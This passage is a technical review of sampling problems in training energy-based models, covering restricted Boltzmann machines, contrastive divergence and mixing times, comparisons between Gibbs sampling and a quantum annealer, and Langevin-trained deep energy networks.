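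Near the threshold, chains mix slowly even without a barrier, because the distribution is broad and nearly flat along one direction and each chain moves across it slowly. Above the threshold, a barrier separates the two modes, as in the Curie–Weiss model. But chains that are already running when the modes separate can end up on both sides, so the samples can still cover both modes despite the barrier.

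The same conflict between strong weights and fast sampling appears in work on new sampling hardware, where *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) calls it the mixing–expressivity tradeoff. The paper points out that the tradeoff biases training and also increases the number of steps needed per sample afterwards. The tradeoff doesn't apply to a free unit connected only to units with fixed values, because one draw then gives an exact sample however strong the connections are.

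### The cost of a more accurate model

Dabelow and Ueda (2022), in *Three Learning Stages and Accuracy-Efficiency Tradeoff of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, measured this cost in RBMs small enough for an exact comparison with the target distribution. Their loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood a model loses compared with the true distribution. Their measure of sampling cost was the integrated autocorrelation time,

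τ_int = 1 + 2 Σₙ ρ(n), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

where ρ(n) is now the autocorrelation of the visible units themselves. Estimating an average from a chain takes about τ_int times as many samples as estimating it from independent ones.

Training went through three stages. First, the RBM learned how often each visible unit is on, and τ_int stayed near 1. The best loss a model can reach in this way is the target's total correlation, the divergence between the target and a distribution with the same averages but independent units. To improve further, the RBM had to represent dependencies between units, and τ_int rose. In this second stage, the loss stayed above a limit of roughly

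loss ≥ (total correlation) · τ_int^(−α)

In most of the examples, α was about 1/2, so halving the loss took about four times as many steps per independent sample. Reducing the loss to a tenth of the total correlation took about 100 steps. One exception was a model of a quantum magnet measured along a particular axis, where α was between 6 and 8 and greater accuracy took few extra steps. In the third stage, the loss stopped falling or rose while τ_int kept growing.

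Dabelow and Ueda found a similar relation when they trained RBMs with four or five visible units on exact averages, without any sampling, so the limit is not a side effect of inaccurate gradients. Changing the number of hidden units, the batch size or the training method hardly changed the relation between loss and τ_int in the second stage, but it shifted the start of the third stage. Longer chains reached a lower loss than CD-1, and so did persistent chains of the same length. If the k = 10 model is already in the third stage, this fits the finding that k = 10 and k = 10,000 give models that mix very differently after the same number of updates.

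Since τ_int measures how fast a model mixes, it can also guide training. In preliminary experiments, Dabelow and Ueda made k, the number of steps per update, proportional to the current τ_int and reached a lower loss than with k fixed at 1. The relation between accuracy and the amount of sampling computation stayed the same.

### Falling likelihood in small models

A model's likelihood can fall if training continues after its chains have become too short. In *Empirical Analysis of the Divergence of Gibbs Sampling Based Learning Algorithms*, Fischer and Igel (2010) found steady declines with contrastive divergence, persistent chains and a faster-moving variant of them, especially when the target distribution was hard to learn.

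Later experiments used an RBM with 16 hidden units, trained on bars and stripes, a set of 4 × 4 images in which either every row or every column has a single colour. Computing the partition function Z for this model takes only 65,536 terms, so the exact likelihood could be tracked during training. With few sampling steps per update, the median log-likelihood over 25 runs rose at first and then fell steadily. With more steps, it peaked higher and declined less.

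Weight decay can prevent the decline, but only within a limited range of strengths. With CD-1 on the same images, a strength of 0.0005 worked, but 0.00005 did not stop the decline and 0.05 kept the likelihood low throughout. *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning*, by contrast, reports good results from simple variants of contrastive divergence without weight decay, as long as the learning rate is suitable. However, its fast-learning runs were more likely to diverge and needed a rule for when to stop.

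Fischer and Igel also found that the reconstruction error, a common way to monitor training, did not reveal the decline. This error is the difference between an image and the image one Gibbs step later. Dabelow and Ueda point out that it shrinks as successive states become more alike, so a low value can mean that the chain hardly moves.

In the model with five visible units, the loss still rose late in training when Dabelow and Ueda replaced the samples in CD-1 with their exact expected values, so sampling noise cannot be the only cause of the decline. Missed modes are not necessarily the cause, because any chain that is too short gives a biased gradient.

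### Recent experiments on finite-time training

In 2026, Tulinski and colleagues extended these findings by training a small RBM whose divergence from the true distribution they could calculate exactly, and varying the amount of sampling per update. With less sampling, the leading singular values of the weights became too large and the samples got worse late in training, so stopping early helped. They derived the same overshoot for the spherical Boltzmann machine.

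*Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (Süleymanoğlu, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which the chains stop moving. If the inputs to all units grow without limit, the share of units that change in each step goes to zero. A persistent chain then supplies the same state at every update, so the negative phase becomes constant. Unless this constant matches the data average, the weights keep drifting at a constant rate, as the mixture weight did in the example with two Gaussians. The theorem does not prove that ordinary training reaches this point.

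Weight decay limits the drift, but the limit can be far too high to keep the chains moving. With a strength of 10⁻⁴, as in Süleymanoğlu's experiments, a constant gap of 0.01 between the data average and the negative phase lets a weight grow to 0.01/10⁻⁴ = 100. Even with an input of 10, a unit changes in fewer than one step in 10,000.

Süleymanoğlu's remedy divides the energy by a temperature that rises when units change less often than they recently did. A second term raises the temperature when the average energies of the data and the samples differ. The experiments used PCD-1 to train RBMs with 512 hidden units on MNIST for 400 passes through the data.

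| Temperature | Test log-likelihood | Effective sample size when estimating Z |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | −714 ± 16 | 65 |
| Fixed at a tuned value | −689 ± 8 | 66 |
| Adaptive | −685 ± 9 | 311 |

The effective sample size, which measures how evenly the 3,900 annealed samples contribute to the estimate of Z, improved almost fivefold with the adaptive temperature. But most of the gain in likelihood came from choosing a better fixed temperature, and the remaining 5-nat difference is smaller than the spread between runs. Dividing the energy by a constant is also equivalent to shrinking all the weights and biases.

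All three models have lower log-likelihoods than a model that turns each of the 784 pixels on with probability 1/2, whose log-likelihood is −543. Either the models fit the digits very badly or something is wrong with the evaluation, so the experiment is weak evidence about how adaptive temperature would affect a well-trained RBM.

### Good samples from a wrong energy

The decline in likelihood matters less to someone who only wants samples. Decelle and colleagues found that Rdm-50 produced images as good as those from PCD-1000 late in training, in about a twentieth of the training time. The best quality reached during sampling hardly depended on k, and in an Rdm-100 model it kept improving with more updates after the likelihood had stopped rising. The method also worked on images of faces and on human genetic data, and researchers have used it with neural network energies.

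They therefore recommend choosing k according to the purpose of the model. For generating data, they use short chains with random starts and stop sampling after the same number of steps as in training. For learning the distribution itself, they recommend chains longer than the mixing time, which requires k to increase.

After short-chain training, the energy can no longer be read as a log-probability, because the useful distribution is p_k, the distribution of a chain after k steps, and not exp(−E(x))/Z, which the chain approaches in the long run. The distribution p_k depends on the starting states, the update rule and k as well as on the energy, and there is usually no practical way to compute p_k(x) for a given image.

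This affects any use of the model that compares energies. If one image has an energy 5 lower than another, it is 148 times as probable under the model, but a sampler that stops after k steps may produce both equally often. Someone who used the Rdm-100 model's energies to judge how typical a digit is would greatly overrate 1s. The problem is serious in biology and physics, where researchers train RBMs partly to interpret the learned distribution. The energy can still contain useful information about which variables depend on each other, as Agoritsas and colleagues showed in their Ising experiments.

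### Slow mixing and missed modes

A long mixing time alone does not prove that the training samples missed a mode. Chains also mix slowly near a phase transition, and chains that rarely move between modes can still sample them correctly if the right share of chains starts in each mode.

The excess of 1s is an example of weight misallocation. The Rdm-100 chains reached all ten digits during training, so the negative phase included every digit. But the chains were too short to reach the long-run proportions that the energy assigns to the digits. Training matched the proportions at about 100 steps to the data and left the long-run proportions wrong.

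The CD-100 model provides stronger evidence of missed modes. Its training chains started at real images and ran for 100 steps, but chains in the trained model took about 3,000 steps to stop producing digits. Late in training, few if any training chains can have reached the regions without digits, so the negative phase could not raise the energy there. The long runs also suggest that these regions hold most of the probability. For example, if chains took an average of 3,000 steps to leave the digit regions and 100,000 to return, detailed balance would give the digits only about 3% of the probability. Decelle and colleagues did not measure the return time, but the chains did not produce digits again during the runs.

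The results on human genetic data are harder to interpret. The data set records 805 binary genetic variables for about 5,000 individuals and has several distant clusters. The chains mixed in fewer than 50 steps until about 3,000 training updates, but soon afterwards the mixing time exceeded 10,000 steps. Samples from an Rdm-100 model covered the data well after 100 steps, but after 1,000 steps they had gathered in a small part of it. Decelle and colleagues attribute this to chains trapped in local maxima of the probability. It could also be that the model was badly trained and gives those few regions most of its probability, in which case the chains were moving towards the model's true distribution.

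Autocorrelation cannot settle this question. Dabelow and Ueda warn that if chains rarely move between regions and nobody notices, the estimated autocorrelation time can be far too short, because it reflects only movement within a region. Agreement between chains started from random states and chains started from data is better evidence, but both sets could still miss the same mode.

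## Counts of the local minima that Gibbs sampling finds and misses

Autocorrelation cannot reveal a mode that no chain enters. A more direct approach is to list the modes that one sampler reaches and compare them with those that a different sampler reaches. A group at Mississippi State University did this for small RBMs, with a quantum annealer as the second sampler, and the two lists differed greatly. The implications for training depend on how much two lists from the same sampler would differ and how much probability the missed modes hold.

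### Cooling samples and heating minima

To find the mode that a sampled state belongs to, the group cools the state to zero temperature. At temperature T, an RBM unit with total input a turns on with probability σ(a/T). At T = 0, the unit always turns on if a is positive and off if a is negative, so an update never raises the energy. The procedure updates the two layers in turn until no unit changes, then compares the final states bit by bit and keeps one copy of each.

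Koshka and Novotny measure a mode's barrier by starting a chain at the minimum, raising the temperature, and cooling each state the chain visits to see whether it returns to the same minimum. The escape time is the average number of steps the chain takes before a visited state cools to a different minimum. By Arrhenius' law, the logarithm of this time rises linearly with 1/T, and the slope is the barrier. For example, if a chain needs 40 steps to escape at T = 1 and 800 at T = 0.5, the logarithm rises by ln 20 ≈ 3.0 while 1/T rises by 1, so the barrier is about 3. Koshka and Novotny use the low-temperature end of the line, where chains almost always leave by the lowest pass. As a check, they record the energy of the last state before each escape.

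They treat each mode as a well with vertical walls and compute its width by dividing the number of sampled states below the top of the barrier by the barrier height. A shallow mode therefore counts as wider than a deep one with the same number of states. For example, 300 states give a width of 100 if the barrier height is 3, but 30 if it is 10. The width also ignores how the energies of those states are distributed, so it does not give the mode's mass.

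### Comparisons with a quantum annealer

The D-Wave quantum annealer is built to find the lowest-energy state of a network of two-valued units. It starts its quantum bits in an equal superposition of all states and gradually switches on the energy function. Quantum tunnelling can take it through barriers that a classical chain would have to climb. It often ends in a higher-energy state, and a single request returns up to 10,000 results. The annealer can reveal that a mode exists, but its results do not follow the model's distribution at T = 1, so the number of times it finds a mode is not an estimate of that mode's probability.

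Koshka and Novotny used CD-5 to train an RBM with 64 visible and 64 hidden units on 1,024 small images of the digits 0 to 7. To find modes with Gibbs sampling, they ran a chain for one step from each training image and cooled the result. The annealer found about twice as many modes, but it missed roughly 60–80% of the modes that Gibbs sampling found. The annealer may have had a much larger sample than Gibbs sampling, because the paper gives the number of anneals as 10,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. On a simpler data set of bars and stripes, the annealer found fewer modes than Gibbs sampling and missed more than 98% of the Gibbs modes.

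On the digits, Gibbs sampling and the annealer both found the minima with the lowest energies. Most of the modes that only the annealer found had higher energies, but a significant number had medium to low energies. Some of these modes were shallow and others were deep. Both methods found the four modes with the highest barriers, but Gibbs sampling missed the four widest modes. This may be partly because the definition of width favours modes with low barriers.

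In *Comparison of D-Wave Quantum Annealing and Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, El Yazizi, Khan and Koshka (2025) repeated the comparison with newer hardware and samples of equal size. Their main RBM had 74 visible and 74 hidden units, and they trained it on 1,000 images of all ten digits. To get 10,000 Gibbs samples, they ran ten chains from each training image. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training images.

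| Epochs | Samples per method | Annealer's modes that Gibbs missed | Gibbs modes that the annealer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | About 20% | 9% |
| 600 | 10,000 | More than 80% | More than 70% |
| 600 | 1,000 | More than 91% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 94% | 93% |

The number of minima grew steeply during training. From 10,000 Gibbs samples, the researchers found 145 minima after 20 epochs and 5,059 after 1,400. The annealer found 14.5% more after 20 epochs and 43.5% more after 1,000. Running the Gibbs chains for 100 steps instead of one hardly changed the number of modes or the share that each method missed. Most of the missed modes had high energies, but some had intermediate or fairly low energies.

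El Yazizi and colleagues conclude that each method finds potentially important modes that the other misses, and that combining the two might give a more representative sample.

### Disagreement from sampling noise

Two runs of the same sampler would also produce different lists. El Yazizi and colleagues acknowledge this for samples of 1,000, but they expected two good samplers to agree on most of the important modes with 10,000 samples. After 1,400 epochs, though, 10,000 Gibbs samples fell into 5,059 minima, an average of only about two samples per minimum. The paper does not report a comparison between two Gibbs runs, which would be the obvious control.

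The result of such a control would depend on how the samples are distributed among the minima, as well as on how many minima a run finds. If all minima were equally likely and the samples independent, finding 5,059 minima in 10,000 samples would imply a total of about 6,400, and a second run would miss about 21% of those the first run found. If half of the samples instead fell into 100 common minima and the other half were spread evenly over 100,000 rare ones, one run would again find about 5,000 minima, but a second run would miss about 93% of them. In that case, sampling noise alone could produce all of the observed disagreement.

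In a follow-up study, *Investigation of D-Wave quantum annealing for training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, El-Yazizi and Koshka (2025) counted the samples in each mode of an RBM of the same size. After 1,400 epochs, with 10,000 samples, a mode in the lowest energy range contained on average 7 annealer samples or 30 classical samples. Most of the high-energy modes contained only one sample.

If a sampler enters a mode seven times per run on average, a second run misses that mode with probability e⁻⁷, or about 0.1%, but if the average is 0.1 times, the probability is about 90%. Two runs of the same sampler would therefore tend to agree at low energies and disagree at high ones, which is also the main pattern in the comparison between Gibbs sampling and the annealer. The few misses at fairly low energies are harder to explain this way, but without a control it is unclear how many to expect.

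The control does not even require a second run. If a sampler enters a mode λ times per run on average, the probability that the first run misses the mode and the second finds it is

e^(−λ) · (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) · (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …)

The terms on the right are the probabilities of exactly one, two and three visits, with alternating signs. Summing over all modes, the expected number that only the second run finds is

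n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − …

where nᵣ is the number of modes that the first run visited exactly r times. These counts are available from any list of cooled samples. The formula assumes independent samples, so it would need some adjustment for Gibbs chains that start from a fixed set of images.

### A search lasting several weeks

A much longer classical search gives better evidence that the samplers differ. In *Comparison of D-Wave Quantum Annealing and Classical Simulated Annealing*, Koshka and Novotny (2019) used simulated annealing, which starts a chain at a high temperature and gradually cools it to zero. They ran it on RBMs with 64 visible and 64 hidden units at several stages of training, and compared the minima it found with those from a single request to the quantum annealer.

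| Classical annealing cycles | Minima found, relative to the quantum annealer | Quantum annealer's minima that the search missed |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million (over a week) | About as many | More than 50–80% |
| About 10 million (several weeks) | 4–5 times as many | More than 30–50% |

Sampling noise cannot explain the second row. In a long series of independent draws, the chance that the next draw finds a new minimum is about n₁, the number of minima seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If the quantum annealer found D minima, the longest simulated annealing search, with 10⁷ cycles, found at most about 5D. Its n₁ could be no larger, so another 10,000 cycles would have found at most about 0.005D new minima. In at most 10,000 anneals, the quantum annealer found at least 60 times that number of minima that the search had missed. The quantum annealer must therefore reach some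 minima far more easily than simulated annealing does.

Koshka and Novotny attributed the difference to the size of the basins of attraction. They counted the sampled states that lay above a mode's lowest barrier but still led back to its minimum on cooling. Modes that both methods found had 2.7 to 6.2 times as many such states as modes that only the quantum annealer found, depending on the stage of training. This held for shallow and deep modes, and for narrow and wide ones. Simulated annealing, like short chains from random starts, rarely ends in a mode with a small basin, even if the mode is deep.

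The longest search found all the minima with the lowest energies. All the minima with the highest barriers were also on both lists. Most of the minima that the search missed had high energies, and some had intermediate energies.

These results do not carry over directly to training, because simulated annealing starts from random states at a high temperature, whereas contrastive divergence starts at the data and samples at T = 1. A mode with a small basin is hard to reach from a random state but easy to reach from a training image already inside its basin.

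### Minima that do not trap chains

The number of minima that El Yazizi and colleagues found is evidence that most of them do not trap Gibbs chains. They drew 10,000 samples by running ten one-step chains from each of 1,000 training images. If every chain had stayed in the mode where it started, they would have found at most 1,000 minima. They found 5,059, so the ten chains from an image ended in at least five different minima on average. If chains often reach a mode from a training image in a single step, no high barrier can separate the two.

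Two minima can exist with almost no barrier between them. In a model with one visible and one hidden unit, a weight of 1 between them and both biases −1/2, the states 00 and 11 have energy 0 and the mixed states have energy 1/2, so cooling finds two minima. But from 00, the hidden unit turns on with probability σ(−1/2) ≈ 0.38, and a full Gibbs step changes the visible unit with probability 0.47. An independent sample would change it with probability 0.5, so the chain mixes almost perfectly in one step. Counting minima by cooling still gives two modes, and a short list that contains only one of them would count as having missed the other.

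Low barriers are especially likely in these experiments because the annealer can represent only a limited range of weights. Koshka and Novotny used weight decay to keep all weights below 0.5 in absolute value, and El Yazizi and colleagues kept theirs between −1 and 1. An RBM trained without this limit could have larger weights and higher barriers. Training longer also changed the mix of barriers. In the simulated annealing study, Koshka and Novotny found a few very deep modes and many shallow ones after a few epochs, and more barriers of medium height after 1,400 epochs.

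Low barriers would also explain why 100 Gibbs steps gave nearly the same result as one. If one step is enough to spread the chains over many minima, further steps only replace one random selection of minima with another. Chains can still be stuck within a large group of minima, for example if they move freely among thousands that all look like a 3 but never reach one that looks like a 7. Detecting such a group requires measuring the barriers around it as well as listing the individual minima.

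### The importance of the missed modes

The lists contain no estimate of mass, which determines how much a missed mode changes the gradient. El-Yazizi and Koshka argue that the two samplers differ mainly at high energies, where states have little probability, and that this is why the annealer has not improved training. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the energies alone. If 4,000 modes are as wide as the lowest mode but have minima 8 units higher, each has only e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003 of the lowest mode's mass, but together they have about 1.3 times its mass. Judging whether the missed modes matter therefore requires an estimate of their total mass, which depends on their number, widths and energies.

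El Yazizi and colleagues argue that even narrow modes should be counted, because low-energy minima often lie at or near a training image. They explain that an image's probability is a sum over all hidden states, so training can raise it by lowering the energy of the image paired with particular hidden states. A sampler that misses such a mode may therefore prevent the model from learning the corresponding image properly.

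This argument applies mainly to the modes that the annealer missed. The Gibbs chains started at every training image and took one step before cooling, so they had a good chance of finding any mode that contained a training image. The modes they missed are more likely to lie away from the data. The harm from such a spurious mode depends on how much probability it takes from the data, and a narrow one takes little. If the chains do miss a narrow mode near a training image, the gradient error is also small while the mode has little mass. That mass can grow as training continues, but the mode then becomes easier to find.

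None of these comparisons shows that the missed modes harmed training, because the researchers trained the RBMs with ordinary contrastive divergence and used the annealer only on the trained RBMs. El-Yazizi and Koshka tested the effect directly by starting one-step chains either all at minima from the annealer or half at such minima and half at training images. Neither version improved on CD-1, which reached a similar log-likelihood and classified digits slightly better for most of the training. They could average only three runs of the mixed version, compared with ten for each of the others.

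This is evidence against a large benefit from the annealer's extra modes, but it doesn't prove that missed modes are harmless. When the annealer found more minima than El-Yazizi and Koshka needed, they chose among them by energy, ignoring width, so the negative phase did not weight the modes by their mass. They also suspect that the annealer represented the RBM imperfectly, and they estimated the log-likelihoods by annealed importance sampling, which can also miss modes.

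### Barriers between groups of minima

The barriers that matter most for training separate whole groups of minima, such as two kinds of image. Roussel and colleagues looked for these barriers by running long Gibbs chains in trained RBMs and checking which kind of data the chains produced. One model learned 10 × 10 images of either bars or stripes. After a short training run, its chains could move between patterns but produced noisy images. After long training, they stayed in a single configuration of bars or stripes for thousands of steps.

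Another model learned artificial protein sequences of 27 amino acids from two families, each of which folds into a different shape. Chains that started in one family produced diverse, high-quality sequences that differed from the training data, but never moved to the other family. As in the model trained only on 0s and 1s, too many hidden units would have had to change at once. Roussel and colleagues recorded a sequence every 250 Gibbs steps, which was longer than the chain took to lose its similarity to earlier states. By that measure, the chain was mixing well. A count of minima might also have suggested good mixing, since the chain visited many different sequences.

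Intermediate minima can make such a crossing much easier. Roussel and colleagues analysed a model in which two groups of visible units are each attached mainly to their own hidden unit, and a few visible units are attached to both. The model has two lowest minima, in which both groups point the same way, and two higher ones, in which they point opposite ways. Along the most probable path between the lowest minima, one group reverses, the system stays for a while in a higher minimum, and then the other group reverses. A simulated chain with 400 visible units took this route. With four hidden units in a ring, each sharing visible units with its neighbours, the hidden units most probably reverse one after another around the ring.

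Because the chain can pause, it does not have to make the whole climb at once. Suppose each reversal requires a climb of 5 in free energy. Two separate climbs take time of order 2e⁵ ≈ 300, whereas reversing both groups together requires a climb of about 10 and takes time of order e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. The other digits probably help chains move between 0s and 1s in the same way. The heating method measures only the lowest exit from one minimum, and that exit may lead to a nearly identical image. Finding the barrier between two digits would require following the whole path between them.

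## Experiments with deep neural network energy functions

Energy-based models of photographs usually compute the energy with a deep neural network, which takes in an image and outputs one number. Gibbs sampling is impractical for these models because it would have to redraw the pixels one at a time. Researchers use Langevin dynamics instead, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the energy with respect to every pixel.

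The chains run for tens to hundreds of steps per parameter update, starting from noise, training images or a sample buffer. A buffer is a form of persistent chains that stores the final states of thousands of earlier chains. Each update continues a random selection of these chains and returns their new final states to the buffer. With 10,000 stored images and 100 chains per update, a given chain continues about once in 100 updates, and the energy function keeps changing in between.

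### The energy difference between data and samples

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, analysed such training through one quantity:

d = ⟨E⟩_data − ⟨E⟩_samples

Each update lowers the energy of the data and raises that of the samples, so if the samples stay where they are, it lowers d, the data energy minus the sample energy. This widens the gap between the two energies when d is negative, which Nijkamp and colleagues call expansion, and narrows it when d is positive, which they call contraction.

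The two kinds of update tend to alternate. Expansion makes the energy steeper, so the next chains descend further in the same number of steps. Their energies may then fall below those of the data, which leads to contraction. Contraction flattens the energy, so the next chains descend less. In the experiments, d and the average slope along the chains rose and fell together and tended to reverse within about four updates. Training fails if one kind of update persists, because repeated expansion can make the slope grow without limit and repeated contraction can leave the energy the same for every image.

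A value of d that oscillates around zero therefore indicates stable training, but not accurate sampling. Suppose the last layer of the network computes E(x) = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(x) + b. The gradient estimate for wⱼ is ⟨hⱼ⟩_samples − ⟨hⱼ⟩_data. Multiplying this by wⱼ and summing over j gives −d. So d is zero whenever the gradient estimate is zero, even if the chains have missed most of the probability mass. This also explains why the RBM samples of Decelle and colleagues had the same average energy as real images after about k steps, but not after longer runs.

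### Chains that never converge

Nijkamp and colleagues found that whether the chains converged did not affect the stability of training or the quality of images from short chains. In one experiment, they ran 100 steps from uniform noise and removed the random term from the Langevin update, which reduces it to gradient descent. The trained networks still generated realistic digits, flowers and faces. Gradient descent does not account for a mode's width, so these images cannot have been samples from exp(−E)/Z.

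The training succeeds because the network can adjust the slope of its energy function to the length of the chains. In K steps with step size ε and average slope v, a chain moves roughly K(ε²/2)v. Training adjusts v until this matches the distance from the initial noise to a typical image. If the updates contain too little random noise, doubling K therefore just halves v, and the chains mix no better.

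Measurements by Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* show the effect. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 colour photographs and scored the samples by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better.

| Langevin steps K | Average slope | K × slope | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.78 | 39 | 213 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 39 | 183 |
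| 25 | 1.76 | 44 | 92 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 49 | 68 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49 | 64 |

The number of steps varies by a factor of 20, but the number of steps times the slope varies by only about a quarter. If the whole energy were steeper by the same factor as the measured slope, a barrier of height 1 in the 100-step model would have height 16 in the 5-step model. Training with short chains would then produce an energy that is harder to sample, as with RBMs.

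The FID column exaggerates the benefit of longer chains. Nijkamp and colleagues added noise to the training images to keep training stable, and shorter chains needed more of it. With the same added noise as the 10-step model, a 100-step model had an FID of 133, which reduces the gap from 119 points to 50. Without this noise, training with very short chains may have no solution, much like the Gaussian model below its minimum sampling time.

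They proposed to discard the energy and keep the K-step chain as the model. The chain then acts as an image generator, with the starting noise as its random input. They justify this with the fixed-point theorem, which states that the samples match the data's averages when training converges. The lack of mixing becomes useful because the final image still depends on the starting noise. They could blend smoothly between two faces by blending their starting points, which would be impossible if the chain's output no longer depended on where it started. Dai and Du take the same view of energies trained with chains restarted from noise.

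### Long chains and convergent training

The learned energy function itself can be badly wrong. Nijkamp and colleagues ran long Langevin chains on their own non-convergent models and on networks from earlier work, and obtained oversaturated images with much lower energy than the training data. In a model of flower photographs, even chains that started at real images and used a Metropolis-Hastings acceptance test drifted to such states. The 100-step chains used in training had not reached the oversaturated region, so the negative phase had not raised the energy there. Chains from the CD-100 model similarly left the digits.

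To remedy this, they used enough noise in the Langevin updates. With too little noise, chains that start at data or in a buffer only move downhill in energy, so their energies fall below those of the data. Contraction then dominates until the energy is flat. With more noise, the chains also move uphill, and the network has to learn a slope that balances the noise. They recommend a step size close to the standard deviation of the data in its narrowest direction, which was about 0.015 for 32 × 32 images with pixel values from −1 to 1.

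Models trained with 500 MCMC steps per update, a buffer of 10,000 images and a low learning rate still produced realistic images when sampled with long chains. Chains started from noise at every update needed about 20,000 steps for the same result.

Chains can converge in this sense even if they cannot cross between modes. Nijkamp and colleagues count long chains started from data or from a buffer as approximate samples, arguing that the starting states span the modes. However, the proportion of samples in each mode can still be wrong.

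Even an image's average brightness changes very slowly during sampling. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so independent noise of 0.015 in each one changes their mean by only 0.015/√3072 ≈ 0.00027 per step. If brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images and the energy is quadratic in that direction, a chain takes about 1.1 million steps to become largely independent of its starting brightness. The balance between bright and dark images after 500 or even 20,000 steps therefore depends heavily on where the chains started, although changes to the energy during training can move the chains faster.

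### Tests where the true density is known

Nijkamp and colleagues trained energy functions on two artificial two-dimensional distributions, where the learned density can be plotted next to the true one. Training with 100 MCMC steps from noise and a very small step size gave samples that matched the data, but the learned densities were far too concentrated. Training with persistent chains, 500 steps and a larger step size recovered the densities closely. Because the two set-ups differed in initialization, number of steps and step size, the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

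*Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same mismatch between good samples and a wrong density. In *No MCMC for Me*, Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020) trained two-dimensional models using persistent contrastive divergence with several samplers. Training with every sampler led to good samples but a poor density.

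They also ran a test on images of handwritten digits, following an earlier experiment by Song, Garg and colleagues, and took the two score matching results below from that experiment. Their energy function was a normalizing flow called NICE, which has a computable likelihood and allows exact sampling, but they trained it without using either.

| Training method | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exact maximum likelihood | −791 |
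| Generator network in place of Markov chains | −1,138 |
| Sliced score matching | −2,039 |
| Persistent contrastive divergence | −4,207 |
| Denoising score matching | −4,363 |

The persistent chains contained recognisable digits, but exact samples from the same model did not look like digits. This is stronger evidence than samples from long Langevin runs, because exact samples do not depend on mixing.

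A normalizing flow's probabilities add to one for any parameter values, so ln Z and its derivative are always zero. The correct negative phase is therefore zero, and anything the chains contributed to the gradient was error. That error probably explains most of the 3,416-nat gap between persistent chains and exact training, apart from differences in tuning. But the test does not distinguish missed modes from poor sampling within modes. Denoising score matching uses no Markov chains and did even worse, so a low likelihood does not by itself indicate missed modes.

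### Attempts to correct the contrastive divergence gradient

Hinton justified contrastive divergence as a way to reduce a difference between two divergences. With q for the distribution of the chains' final states and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this difference is

D(p_data ‖ p) − D(q ‖ p)

The term that Hinton left out of the gradient arises because changing the energy also changes where the chains end up, and therefore q. In *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, Du, Li and colleagues (2020) measured this term in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found it was not negligible. They argue that training without it can produce an energy that is difficult to sample.

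They estimated the missing term with an extra loss, ⟨E⟩_q + ⟨ln q⟩_q, which adjusts the parameters only through their effect on the chains. The first part is lower when the chains reach lower energies, and they computed its gradient by differentiating through the last Langevin step. The second part is lower when the samples are more diverse, and they estimated it from each sample's distance to the nearest of 100 earlier samples.

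This correction contains no information about modes that the chains miss. Suppose the chains sample perfectly from modes that hold a share ω of the probability. Then D(q ‖ p) is −ln ω, which measures the missing mass. But D(q ‖ p) equals the extra loss plus ln Z, and the method treats ln Z as a constant and omits it. The extra loss equals −ln Z_S, where Z_S is the sum over the covered modes only. This loss can encourage the chains to spread out, but it has the same value whether or not there is a large mode elsewhere.

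To help chains move between modes, Du and colleagues also randomly flipped, recoloured, rescaled or blurred the stored images before continuing the chains. A mirrored photograph looks similar to the original but can be far from it in pixel space, so a flip may take a chain over a barrier that Langevin steps could not cross. In a model of faces, chains from the same starting point all converged to one face without these changes, but reached a variety of faces with them. However, the method always accepts the changes, so the chain's long-run distribution generally differs from the model's.

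Adding the components one at a time on CIFAR-10 gave the following results.

| Component added | FID | Stable training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 169.7 | No |
| Random image changes | 133.8 | No |
| Energy summed over three image resolutions | 53.8 | No |
| Loss for low sample energy | 32.7 | Yes |
| Loss for diverse samples | 25.1 | Yes |

The largest improvement came from the resolutions, which changed the energy function rather than how the sampler moved between modes. The extra loss helped partly by stabilizing training, which allowed it to run longer. Stability also depended on the architecture. Without the extra loss, a standard constraint on the network's weights kept training stable, but training became unstable when the researchers added self-attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of an image.

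### Deep energy-based models in 2025 and 2026

Slow movement between modes helped to shift research away from learning energy functions. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this slowness as a reason for more structured sampling, and describes score-based models, which learn the gradient of the log-density directly. But basic score matching does not solve the problem of getting the modes' relative proportions right. Dai and Du show that it is the small-step limit of contrastive divergence with a single Langevin step, so it compares the data only with points very close to it.

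Short chains remain common in work on explicit energies. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes restarting them from noise or data as a successful way to save computation. Other work improves the starting points, for example by training a generator network to supply them (*Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching*, 2023).

*Energy Matching* (Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues, 2025), a more recent approach, trains the energy in two phases. In the first phase, the energy is trained like a flow model, which transports noise to data.

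1. They pair a batch of noise images with an equal number of training images so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. The network learns an energy whose downhill direction points along the straight line from each noise image to its partner. This phase needs no Markov chains.
2. They add a contrastive loss. Half of its chains start at data and half at noise, and the chains from noise run without random noise at first, then with more of it as they approach the data.

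On CIFAR-10, the method reached an FID of 3.34, compared with 25.1 for Du and colleagues. Image quality levelled off at the sampling time they used.

The pairing also helps with coverage. If 30% of the training images belong to one mode, about 30% of the noise images are paired with images in that mode. A model that learns the paths well can therefore send chains to every mode in roughly the right proportions, without any chain having to cross between modes.

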